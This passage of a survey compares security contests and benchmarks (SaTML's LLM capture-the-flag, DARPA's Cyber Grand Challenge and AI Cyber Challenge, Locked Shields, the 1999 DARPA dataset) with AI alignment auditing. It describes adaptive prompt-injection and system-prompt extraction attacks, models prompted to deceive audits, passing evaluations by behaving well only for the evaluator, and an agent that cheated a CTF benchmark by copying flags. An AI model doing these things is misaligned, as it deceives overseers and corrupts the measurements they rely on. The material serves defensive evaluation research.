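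They advised treating resistance to known attacks only as a sanity check, since for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. The main test should be an attack designed for the defence in question. They also insisted that no automated tool could design such attacks. AutoAttack, the best automated tool at the time, had only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely. That claim now looks weaker. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) set AI agents the task of writing attacks on published image defences, and in recent tests on language models, another language model often adapts the attack to the defence.

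### A secret in a chatbot's instructions

In 2024 the SaTML conference hosted a capture-the-flag contest in which attackers could study each defence before their attempts counted (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). The flag was a random six-character string in a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. The chatbots were GPT-3.5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

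In the defence phase, teams tried to stop the chatbot from revealing the string. They could write instructions for the chatbot's prompt, a program that edited its answers, and a prompt for a language model that also edited them, each at most 512 characters long. A chatbot could keep the secret by refusing every request, so the organisers rejected defences that made it much less useful. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

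In the attack phase, teams could practise on every defence as much as they liked, with a different secret in place. For the scored attempts, the organisers fixed the secret, allowed ten guesses and charged for each new chat. A team that extracted the secret received

score = (max(0, 1050 − 50*c*) + *b*) × 0.85<sup>*n*</sup>

where *c* is the number of chats the team used, *b* is a bonus for speed (normally 200, 100 or 50 points for the first three teams), and *n* is the number of teams that have broken the defence so far. If the first team needs three chats, it gets 1,100 × 0.85 = 935 points. When a second team succeeds after five chats, the first team's score falls to 795 and the second team gets 650. The prize for defenders went to the defence that the fewest teams had broken.

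Attackers got past all 44 defences, but they obtained the secret in only 4 per cent of their 137,063 chats. Anyone who replayed a random sample of those chats would therefore conclude that the defences worked about 96 per cent of the time.

All three winning defences included decoy secrets, which attackers learned to recognise. Some defences let a team check a guess without using up one of its ten, because the chatbot responded differently when its answer contained the true secret. Unlike in an attack-defence CTF, defenders couldn't repair anything once the attack phase had begun. Debenedetti and colleagues consider filters unpromising in general, because they failed here even though the defenders knew exactly which short string to protect.

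### Language-model defences in 2025 and 2026

Newer defences mostly deal with jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads while working for the user, such as an email. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defences against prompt injection and broke all eight.

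In October 2025, a larger re-test by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. The papers that introduced the defences had typically tested them against a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose automated attack with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

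One of their methods was an automated search, in which a language model proposes an attack, gets the defended system's response and tries to improve the attack, up to 800 times. The table compares the success rates of this search and a fixed attack, both tested on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents that use tools such as email. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
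|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks the text to be trusted) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| MELON (reruns the model without the user's request) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |

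The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so its results on that model could not show whether a defence worked. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74 per cent without it.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker knew the defence. On a Llama model, the search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time with no information about how MELON worked, and 95 per cent of the time with a full description.

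The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This comparison favours the humans because hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

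These results do not show that every possible defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because attacks on them could not succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems can do fewer kinds of task.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another exception. An AI attacker that learned from its failures broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a filter that used ordinary program code to check the model's answers leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Similar filters had failed at SaTML, where dozens of human teams attacked them, so this one should face human attackers before anyone relies on it.

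Two other studies show how much measured robustness depends on the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive one for each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the average attack success rate was 21.7 per cent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for the adaptive ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66 per cent when it had the full budget.

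### How strong an attacker to assume

Defenders object that an attacker with unlimited tries and detailed feedback is stronger than many real attackers. Someone who hides instructions on a web page may never learn which model read them or what it did. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that queries cost money and that repeated suspicious queries may attract attention. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, claims robustness only to fixed attacks and calls adaptive ones "a distinct question". Its researchers tried an adaptive attack, but for most of the systems they tested, the attack tool never got enough feedback to improve, so they did not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

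The objection is fair about forecasts, because a success rate after 800 tries does not predict how often attacks will succeed in ordinary use. The objection is weaker when a defence breaks quickly. Half of the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. An attacker can also often practise on their own account or a downloaded copy of the model, and use only the finished attack on the victim.

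Nasr and colleagues assume a well-equipped attacker because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. A company deciding whether to deploy the defence may also want to know how much effort an attack would take. Evaluators can answer both questions by plotting attack success against effort, but a single success percentage is not enough to answer either.

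*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, such as 90 per cent. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time would then have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and would need 230 attempts to reach 90 per cent. Real attempts are less regular. According to the paper, two attackers with similar success on a single attempt can need very different numbers of attempts, and an adaptive attacker also improves along the way.

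A fair budget covers more than the number of attempts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) is about people who copy a model by training another on its answers, but its scheme is useful here too. It specifies how many queries the attacker may make, how many different inputs they have, and what they can see and do through the interface. For the contests in this section, a budget should also state what the attacker knows about the defence, how much computing power and human time they have, and whether suspicious queries can get them locked out. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures effort in computing operations and suggests studying in future work whether the result is worth the attacker's investment.

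Defences being compared also need equal treatment. *APEX* (2026) develops a separate attack for each defence it compares. *RATION* (2026) develops attacks against its own system and replays them on rival defences, and warns that this may make the rivals look stronger than they are.

In an alignment audit, the model itself may be the attacker who knows the defence. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* that models prompted to deceive particular auditing methods could mislead those methods, often into confident wrong answers. They tested only two model organisms, and their red team could refine its prompts using feedback from the auditing methods, which a real misaligned model would probably lack. They also judged each audit separately, and they expect that auditors who combined many questions and several methods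 would more easily catch a deceptive model in an inconsistency.

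## Live contests: capture-the-flag and red-versus-blue exercises

In live security contests, defenders can repair their systems while opponents attack, whereas a published defence stays fixed while researchers re-test it. Defenders must also keep their systems running for ordinary users, which often conflicts with repairing them, so organisers have to score both.

### One round at DEF CON

Twelve teams reached the 2025 final of DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest, which is played in short rounds called ticks. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) explains that in each tick the organisers check which stolen flags the teams have submitted, then place new ones.

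Scoring rules vary from year to year. The rules in Order of the Overflow's *DC CTF 2019 Finals* (2019) gave 40 per cent of the score for attack, 40 per cent for defence and 20 per cent for side contests. Suppose twelve teams run the same message service, and one team exploits a flaw in it against seven of the others. The attacker earns seven attack points. The four teams whose copies held out get one defence point each, as does the attacker if its own copy is safe. If no attack succeeds in a scoring round (a "tick"), nobody earns defence points, so a team earns no points for guarding services that no rival can break.

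Those rules did not score uptime separately, but organisers can also protect it by testing patches before they go live. In 2021, teams attempted 510 patches, and only the 274 that worked went into service, according to Order of the Overflow's *DEFCON CTF finals 2021 (whole game)* (2021). A team whose patch broke the service presumably had to keep running the vulnerable version until it had a working patch.

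### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held an attack-defence CTF in which all the players were computer programs. Seven systems competed in Las Vegas for nearly $4 million, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. They had to work without human help to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, write attacks and install patches over 96 rounds.

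Two of the contest's designers and their co-workers, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring. In each round, a team received a score for each program it was running:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program's functions or used too much time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + *k*/6, where *k* is how many of the six rivals' copies the team exploited. The table shows some possible results for one program in one round.

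| What happens | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team does nothing and no rival breaks in | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| The team does nothing and a rival breaks in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| The team exploits two rivals and stays safe | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 267 |
| The same, but an earlier patch has cut availability to 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.33 | 240 |
| The team exploits all six rivals and stays safe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
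| The team installs a patch | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The last row mattered most because installing a patch took the program out of service for a round. A team with no attack of its own therefore lost 200 points by patching a program that nobody was exploiting. A good patch gained 100 points in each later round in which it stopped a break-in, so the team needed two such rounds to recover the loss. If a rival was already breaking in every round, the team lost only 100 points by patching and recovered them after one round.

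Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, expected rivals to exploit about 70 per cent of the programs and set its system to patch nearly everything early. Rivals exploited only 20 of the 82. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, estimates that the downtime cost about 17,000 points, which is more than the gap between its third place and first. The team recalculated its result under other strategies:

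| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch almost everything early (what the system did) | 254,452 | 3 |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2 |
| Patch a program only after attacking rivals through it | 271,506 | 1 |
| Connect and then do nothing | 255,678 | 3 |

Shellphish's system captured the most flags, and rivals broke into fewer of its programs than anyone else's, yet it scored slightly less than a system that did nothing would have. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) separately calculated from DARPA's raw data that the idle system would have scored 258,500 points, and also placed it third. The winner, Mayhem, actually sat idle for about the last 30 rounds. Both calculations assume that rivals would have attacked the same way whatever the team did, and they may miss attacks that failed only because every opponent had patched.

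The qualifying round avoided this problem because the organisers attacked each patched program through the flaws they had planted, and a team that stopped none of those attacks scored zero. They dropped these attacks from the final because they expected teams to keep changing their programs, which would soon make prepared attacks useless. A team's security score then depended on how well its rivals attacked, and most programs seemed secure because nobody had broken them. Price and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the organisers' attacks might have encouraged teams to defend and shown their patching skills better. Fuzyll identifies the same gap but considers the design sound and blames the result on the difficulty of the task.

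### When rivals can read the patches

During the round of downtime, rivals could download the patched program. DARPA wanted them to look for flaws that the patch had missed or introduced, so that teams could not rely on a patch being hard to understand. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that a rival had accidentally introduced.

Teams planted flaws deliberately because they knew rivals would read their patches. One added an obvious, easily exploited flaw to most of its patched programs. Analysis tools could reach the flawed code, but it never ran on the contest's hardware. Several rivals wasted attacks on the decoy. Multiple teams also hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them, though no rival did. Shellphish knew that a patch could contain code to crash or slow down analysis tools, so it ran only quick checks on rivals' patches and saved its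 heavier analysis for the original programs.

Publishing the patches therefore gave defenders a way to mislead their opponents. Similarly, an opponent who builds a model could mislead its auditor by planting something conspicuous for the auditor's tools to find.

The contestants also found weaknesses in the scoring. One team's attacks stole the secret and then started an endless loop, which tied up the victim's processor and could slow its other programs. The organisers had padded their small programs with unnecessary data and calculations so that patches would not look disproportionately large or slow. Some teams removed the padding and used the saved space and time for general-purpose protections, which the organisers had hoped to discourage.

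The availability measurements were uneven too. Shellphish compared the teams' availability in the first round of each program, before any team could have changed the program. The scores should have been identical, but the teams' averages ranged from 0.982 to 0.999. Because availability multiplies the rest of the score, swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams' measurements could have made up a difference of about 3.2 per cent in the final score, more than the 2.9 per cent between second and third place.

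### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA used planted flaws again in the AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025. Seven systems that used language models searched real open-source software for flaws and tried to repair them. The systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language-model credit, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the language models could not simply recall the answers from training.

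A system had to prove it had found a flaw by supplying an input that triggered it, for example by crashing the program. This earned up to 2 points, and a working patch earned up to 6. The organisers tested patches against every team's inputs, so one team's input could expose another's faulty patch even though the teams did not attack each other. Late answers earned less, and a team with many wrong answers lost part of its score. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before these deductions but finished behind it.

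The systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The previous year's semifinalists found 22 and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70 and later corrected it to 63, which shows that organisers can miscount flaws they planted themselves.

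The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched, and every team had found at least one. The organisers had encouraged this by including eight challenges with no planted flaws. In the semifinal, the systems had found only one such flaw, in the database program SQLite3.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, whether an input that proves a flaw, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a report linking these. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, enough for about 2,400 successful submissions at that price, so many submissions must have concerned the same flaws. Dividing the total by the 72 different flaws DARPA counted gives about $5,000 per flaw, including patching and work that several teams duplicated.

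### Planted flaws and natural ones

This contest is the closest security parallel to an auditing game, because its organisers score systems on planted flaws in the hope that the systems will also find natural ones. The results are somewhat encouraging, since the same systems found both kinds. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in real software outside the contest, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

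The systems found 86 per cent of the planted flaws, but this is still weak evidence of how many natural flaws they missed. Nobody knows how many natural flaws the software contained, so the systems' success rate on those can't be calculated. The two groups also differed in programming language. Of the planted flaws, 40 were in C programs and 23 in Java programs, while 12 of the 18 natural flaws in DARPA's count were in Java programs. An auditing tool's success rate on planted behaviours has the same limits as evidence of what the tool would miss in an ordinary model.

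Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find or repair. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, on the same challenges, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, a general coding agent, patched 33 when the researchers gave it an input that triggered each flaw. A few of the flaws were back doors marked with the word "flag", which a system could repair by deleting them.

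The final scores depended heavily on whether a system kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third of seven phases, and Theori's stopped after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only the basic tools would have finished in the top three. Many of Zhang's group work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but the logs and the fuzzer results support their emphasis on reliability.

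Automatic marking was less dependable for repairs than for discoveries. Human reviewers examined the basic agents' patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause, for instance by limiting how often an endless loop could repeat. A developer who trains an unwanted behaviour out of a model could make the same mistake if they only check whether the behaviour still appears on the test prompts.

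The contest also tested whether systems could reject false alarms. Five of its 13 warnings about possible flaws were wrong. Three teams usually endorsed a warning only if they had an input that proved it, which gave them no way to show that a warning was false. Another team asked a language model to judge each warning and got 10 of the 13 right.

### Locked Shields

In NATO's Locked Shields exercise, teams defend a much larger system. The 2026 edition had 16 teams and more than 4,000 participants from 41 countries, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Each team defended the networks of Berylia, a fictional island state, against about 8,000 attacks over two days. The networks ran power grids, 5G, satellites and, for the first time, an election system.

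Only the blue teams compete. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022), a case study by some of the exercise's organisers, describes the other roles. A red team attacks on behalf of Crimsonia, Berylia's neighbour. A green team builds and runs the infrastructure, a yellow team assesses the blue teams' situation reports, and a white team manages the scenario and the rules.

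The people on the red team attack in real time, but parts of the attack follow a script. They usually try to steal or alter data first and leave attacks on uptime until near the end. Members of the white team play ordinary office workers and will open a malicious file if the red team asks them to. The exercise assumes that the worker has been tricked, so it does not test whether the trick would have worked.

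Blue teams lose points when the red team steals flags or defaces a website. They also have to answer legal questions, deal with the media, examine digital evidence and write reports. In 2022, attacks and uptime carried equal weight so that a team could not gain by taking its systems offline. Technical tasks usually account for 65 to 75 per cent of the score.

The uptime score falls steeply when a service fails. Pihelgas (2019), in *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*, gives a formula that simplifies to

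points = *W*<sup>*U*</sup>

where *W* is the most a service can earn and *U* is the share of the time it was working. A service worth 1,000 points earns about 933 if it works 99 per cent of the time, but only about 500 at 90 per cent. Over the exercise's 16 hours of play, 90 per cent means about an hour and a half of downtime.

Some teams have tried to fool the program that checks uptime by replacing a working website with a static copy or setting up a dummy service that replies to any request. A team that recognised the checker's address could also let it in and block everyone else, including the red team. Pihelgas therefore made the checker look like an ordinary visitor. It changed its address every five to ten minutes, varied the time between visits and identified itself as a normal web browser. It also logged in to online shops and put goods in the basket, which a static copy could not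 handle. An AI model that recognises an evaluation could similarly pass it by behaving well only for the evaluator.

### Do the scores mean anything outside the exercise?

Researchers have little evidence that a good score predicts good work in a real incident. The 2022 case study notes that relatively few studies have objectively tested whether such exercises improve defenders' performance. Its researchers did not test teams before and after Locked Shields because they had limited access to them and could not repeat such a complex set of tasks. They surveyed participants instead, and 93 per cent of those who answered said they would recommend the exercise to colleagues. This is evidence that the event was well run, but it does not show that participants became better defenders.

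Some important skills are also hard to score. Early editions gave extra points for cooperation between teams, but the organisers could not measure it well or reconcile it with competition, according to the researcher Max Smeets. He adds that real cyber conflict has no final day and no clear winner.

It is hard to tell whether the rankings are repeatable. The clearest sign comes from the preliminary run, which a joint team from the University of Tartu and the Estonian Defence League won in March 2026 for the second year in a row (University of Tartu, 2026). If 16 teams were equally good, the previous winner would have only a 1 in 16 chance of winning again. But one repeat win is weak evidence, and it could reflect experience with the format as much as skill at defending networks.

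In the main exercise, countries change partners from year to year. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) reports that Singapore won with Germany in 2025. LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports that Singapore won with Latvia in 2026, while Germany came second with three other partners. Some countries may be consistently strong, but nobody can separate a country's own strength from its partners' contributions or from changes in the exercise.

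### What live play is worth

Live play is good at revealing problems the organisers did not think of. Contestants invented the decoy flaw, the endless loops and the fake websites in response to the rules and to each other, so nobody would have put them into a fixed test. Live play also tests the whole system. In the AI Cyber Challenge, several entries could find and repair difficult flaws but failed when a disk filled up or too many tasks arrived at once. Testing each skill separately would have missed these failures.

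The main drawback of live contests is that organisers can rarely repeat them. DARPA ran each of its two finals once, so a single crash could decide a team's place, and nobody knows how often the same team would have won. Preparation also affects the scores. Before the AI Cyber Challenge, five of the seven teams collected inputs that had been useful for testing similar software. This is sensible for a real defender, but it means the scores don't only measure how well a system handles unfamiliar code.

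Organisers can reduce these problems. DARPA released the raw data from 2016, which let outsiders work out how well an idle system would have done. Price and colleagues advise organisers to test such strategies before the contest, including doing nothing, only attacking and only defending. Zhang and colleagues recommend entering simple baseline systems alongside the contestants and keeping logs detailed enough to explain failures. The 2025 logs were incomplete, so in most cases the researchers could not tell why a system had missed a particular flaw.

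## How security benchmarks wear out

After a contest, the organisers often publish the tasks or data, and researchers keep using them for years as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing systems. A benchmark can become less useful in four ways. It may turn out to contain artefacts, accidental clues that let a system score well without the skill being tested. The answers may leak. Scores may saturate, coming so close to the maximum that a strong system and a mediocre one look alike. Or the real job may change until the test no longer resembles it.

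A well-known late-1990s dataset on computer break-ins suffered from artefacts, saturation and ageing. The best evidence on leaks is more recent and comes from CTF tasks that researchers use to test AI.

### The simulated air base

In 1998 and 1999, DARPA had MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compare intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. The laboratory invented an air force base called Eyrie and generated its network traffic, because recordings of a real network would have exposed private emails and passwords. Real recordings would also have lacked reliable labels, since nobody can know the intention behind every connection (KDnuggets, 2007). Scripts simulated programmers, secretaries and managers who sent mail, browsed the web and logged in to other computers, and a few machines produced traffic that appeared to come from thousands.

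*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the second round, in which eight research groups entered 18 detectors. The groups first received three weeks of traffic, two without attacks and one with a few labelled attacks. Later they received two unlabelled weeks containing about 200 attacks of 58 types. For each suspected attack, a detector had to report the time, the victim's address and a confidence score. An alarm was correct if it gave the right address and a time during the attack or within 60 seconds of it. The laboratory then compared how many attacks each detector found with no more than ten false alarms a day, counting only attacks that the detector was designed to find.

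The best detectors found 72 per cent of the undisguised attacks already known from 1998, but only 19 per cent of the new ones. By then, more than 90 sites had downloaded data from the first round, and both companies and researchers were using it to develop detectors.

### McHugh's critique

John McHugh (2000) published the first detailed criticism in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. He mainly objected that the laboratory had never shown that its simulated traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does. Real networks carry a lot of harmless junk traffic, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and he found no sign that the simulation included it.

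The simulated network also carried little traffic. In 1999 it averaged 38 kilobits a second, or about 411 megabytes a day, between the Eyrie base and the outside world. McHugh reports about 10 megabits a second for a university engineering school with roughly 1,000 workstations. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector that raised ten a day at Eyrie would raise about 2,600 a day at the school.

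McHugh also objected to the mix of attacks. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to take full control of a machine and only 64 probes, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses, although probes are by far the most common attack in practice. A detector's overall success rate in the test was therefore a poor guide to its success elsewhere. Most of the attacks targeted a handful of machines, so a team could have improved its score by ignoring the others, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

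Lippmann and colleagues had already conceded some of this. They warned that the low false-alarm rates might be due to light, regular traffic, and planned to check the rates on a live network. They defended the volume of traffic as typical of a small air force base in 1998, and small enough for other researchers to download. McHugh accepted that detectors were bad at finding new attacks, because that result hardly depended on the background traffic. He thought the laboratory could have learned it with much less work.

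### Detecting attacks from one byte

McHugh had worked mostly from published descriptions. Mahoney and Chan (2003) examined the traffic itself in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* and showed how much the flaws mattered. They built a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte in the header of each packet that opened a connection. During training, it recorded which of the 256 possible values occurred, and afterwards it raised an alarm whenever a new one appeared.

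Using the third byte of the sender's address, this detector found 79 of 177 attacks (45 per cent), with 43 false alarms over the two weeks. The top four systems in the real evaluation had found between 40 and 55 per cent of the attacks they were designed to detect. The method worked because only 29 outside addresses opened connections to the simulated base in the two attack-free weeks, so an attacker's address was usually new. A university server that Mahoney and Chan recorded for comparison received connections from 24,924 addresses, nearly half of which appeared only once.

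Another clue was a counter in each packet that every router reduces by one. Attack packets often had a value of 126 or 253, while ordinary ones had 127 or 254. Mahoney and Chan believe the values differed because the laboratory generated the attacks and the background traffic on different machines.

They then mixed the university's traffic into the simulation, and the address byte no longer detected any attacks. They repeated the test with five serious detectors, four of them their own, and judged whether each detection was based on a real feature of the attack. An unfamiliar address, for example, does not indicate an attack on a public website, because strangers visit it all the time. The table gives results at 100 false alarms, except for SPADE, which was allowed 200.

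| Detector | Attacks found in simulated traffic | Of these, for a plausible reason | Attacks found in mixed traffic | Of these, for a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Judgements of plausibility were partly subjective, and the real traffic came from one server. But the detectors lost more than half their detections, and most of the lost detections had depended on artefacts or on clues that real traffic would hide. Auditing tools that rely on traces of narrow finetuning have the same problem.

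### The KDD Cup data

Far more people used a simplified version of the 1998 traffic. For the KDD Cup, a machine-learning contest in 1999, organisers turned the recordings into millions of connection records, each with 41 features and a label marking it as normal or as a particular attack. Anyone could train a classifier on this table without knowing much about networks.

Ten years later, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009) reported in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that removing duplicate records shrank the training set by 78 per cent and the test set by 75 per cent. Most of the duplicates were attacks, because flooding a machine with traffic produces a huge number of identical connections. Two kinds of flood made up over 71 per cent of the original test set, and normal connections another 19 per cent. A detector that recognised those two floods and called everything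 else normal would be right about 90 per cent of the time but miss every break-in.

The researchers also measured how easy the records were to classify by training seven standard machine-learning methods three times each, using default settings. All 21 classifiers were right on 98 per cent of the training records and about 86 per cent of the test records. Many papers had taken their test records from the training set, where even a very simple method scores about 98 per cent, so even a very good new method could hardly stand out.

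Duplicates could also make a method look worse than it was. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, scored only 65 per cent on the original test set, largely because it misjudged one record that occurred very often. Tavallaee and colleagues made a cleaned version, NSL-KDD, by removing the duplicates and choosing the remaining records so that difficult ones made up a larger share. Of the seven methods they tested, only the support vector machine scored higher on the cleaned version.

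### Why researchers kept using the data

Nine years after McHugh's critique, Tavallaee and colleagues still described the KDD data as the most widely used for testing anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal and report departures from it. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) note in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* that researchers also widely used the original traffic, despite its known artefacts. Engen, Vincent and Phalp report in *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set* that published results on the KDD data disagreed with each other.

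Researchers usually defended using these datasets by saying that nothing better was available. Mahoney and Chan called the 1999 data the largest public benchmark of its kind and thought most of the attacks were realistic, so they preferred to repair it with real traffic. They also argued that old attacks are good enough for testing an anomaly detector, because it uses no prior information about any attack. Tavallaee and colleagues admitted that NSL-KDD still had some of the problems McHugh had described, but recommended it because there were so few public alternatives.

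A flawed benchmark can still expose a bad detector, since a detector that fails on easy data will probably fail on harder data. The benchmark's defenders also hoped to use it to compare methods, even if the absolute scores meant little. McHugh had reason to doubt this, because Stephen Moshier, an early speech recognition researcher, had told him that such comparisons were generally invalid in that field. Their outcome changed with the test recordings until researchers used far more of them. The support vector machine's improvement on the cleaned data also suggests that comparisons depend on the test data.

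Meanwhile, networks were changing. The laboratory had embedded many of its attacks in telnet sessions, an old, unencrypted way of logging in to another computer. By late 2002, the university server that Mahoney and Chan recorded had no telnet traffic because its users logged in through an encrypted replacement. Mahoney and Chan also noted that encryption was becoming more common and would hide message contents from detectors that watch the network.

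Few of the methods that did well on these data were used in practice. Tavallaee and colleagues contrast published detection rates of 98 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, with the small number of commercial products that used anomaly detection. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain this gap in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), arguing that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new and malicious. Normal traffic also varies enormously, every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and an analyst can do little with an alarm that only marks something as unusual. Most of these difficulties do not appear in a benchmark with tidy traffic and few visitors.

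### CTF tasks as tests of AI

CTF tasks looked like a much better basis for a benchmark. Experts write them for people to solve, and marking is automatic. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes several suites that researchers have collected from old tasks. InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks at high-school level. NYU CTF Bench has about 200 from university contests held between 2017 and 2023. Cybench has 40 from four professional contests held between 2022 and 2024, and it rates each task's difficulty by how quickly human teams solved it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used such suites to evaluate new models.

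Scores vary greatly with the model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores between 17 and 27 per cent on Cybench for four open models, each given ten attempts per task, and takes this as a sign of the limits of frontier models. But these were older models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, and the strongest systems now do far better in real contests.

Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, who run a student competition programme at the University of Warwick, report in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) that AI now reliably solves easy and intermediate tasks in cryptography, web security and the exploitation of compiled programs. At the Insomni'hack contest in 2026, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 tasks. A suite of 40 tasks from 2022 to 2024 can therefore barely distinguish between the best models of late 2026.

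Early chatbots could write short scripts but couldn't run a debugger or take in a large program. Macaulay and colleagues attribute later progress to agents that use debuggers and similar tools and correct their own mistakes, and to models that can process about a million tokens at once, compared with 8,000 to 16,000 in the first widely used models. Players noticed a sudden improvement around January and February 2026.

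The study, from July, also concludes that language models still fail at advanced lattice-based cryptography because they cannot produce new mathematics. That conclusion was outdated by November, when Anthropic published its results on lattice-based cryptography.

### Write-ups, flags and training data

After a contest, participants publish write-ups that explain how they solved each task, often including the flag. A model's training data may include these write-ups, or an agent with internet access may look them up during the test.

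In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave an agent called D-CIPHER a web search tool, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent. Some rise was to be expected, since human players also search the web for techniques, but the logs showed 71 attempts to cheat. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in eight it used a write-up. For one task, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every answer, and printed the flag. An AI investigator with web access could look up the planted behaviour of a published model organism just as easily.

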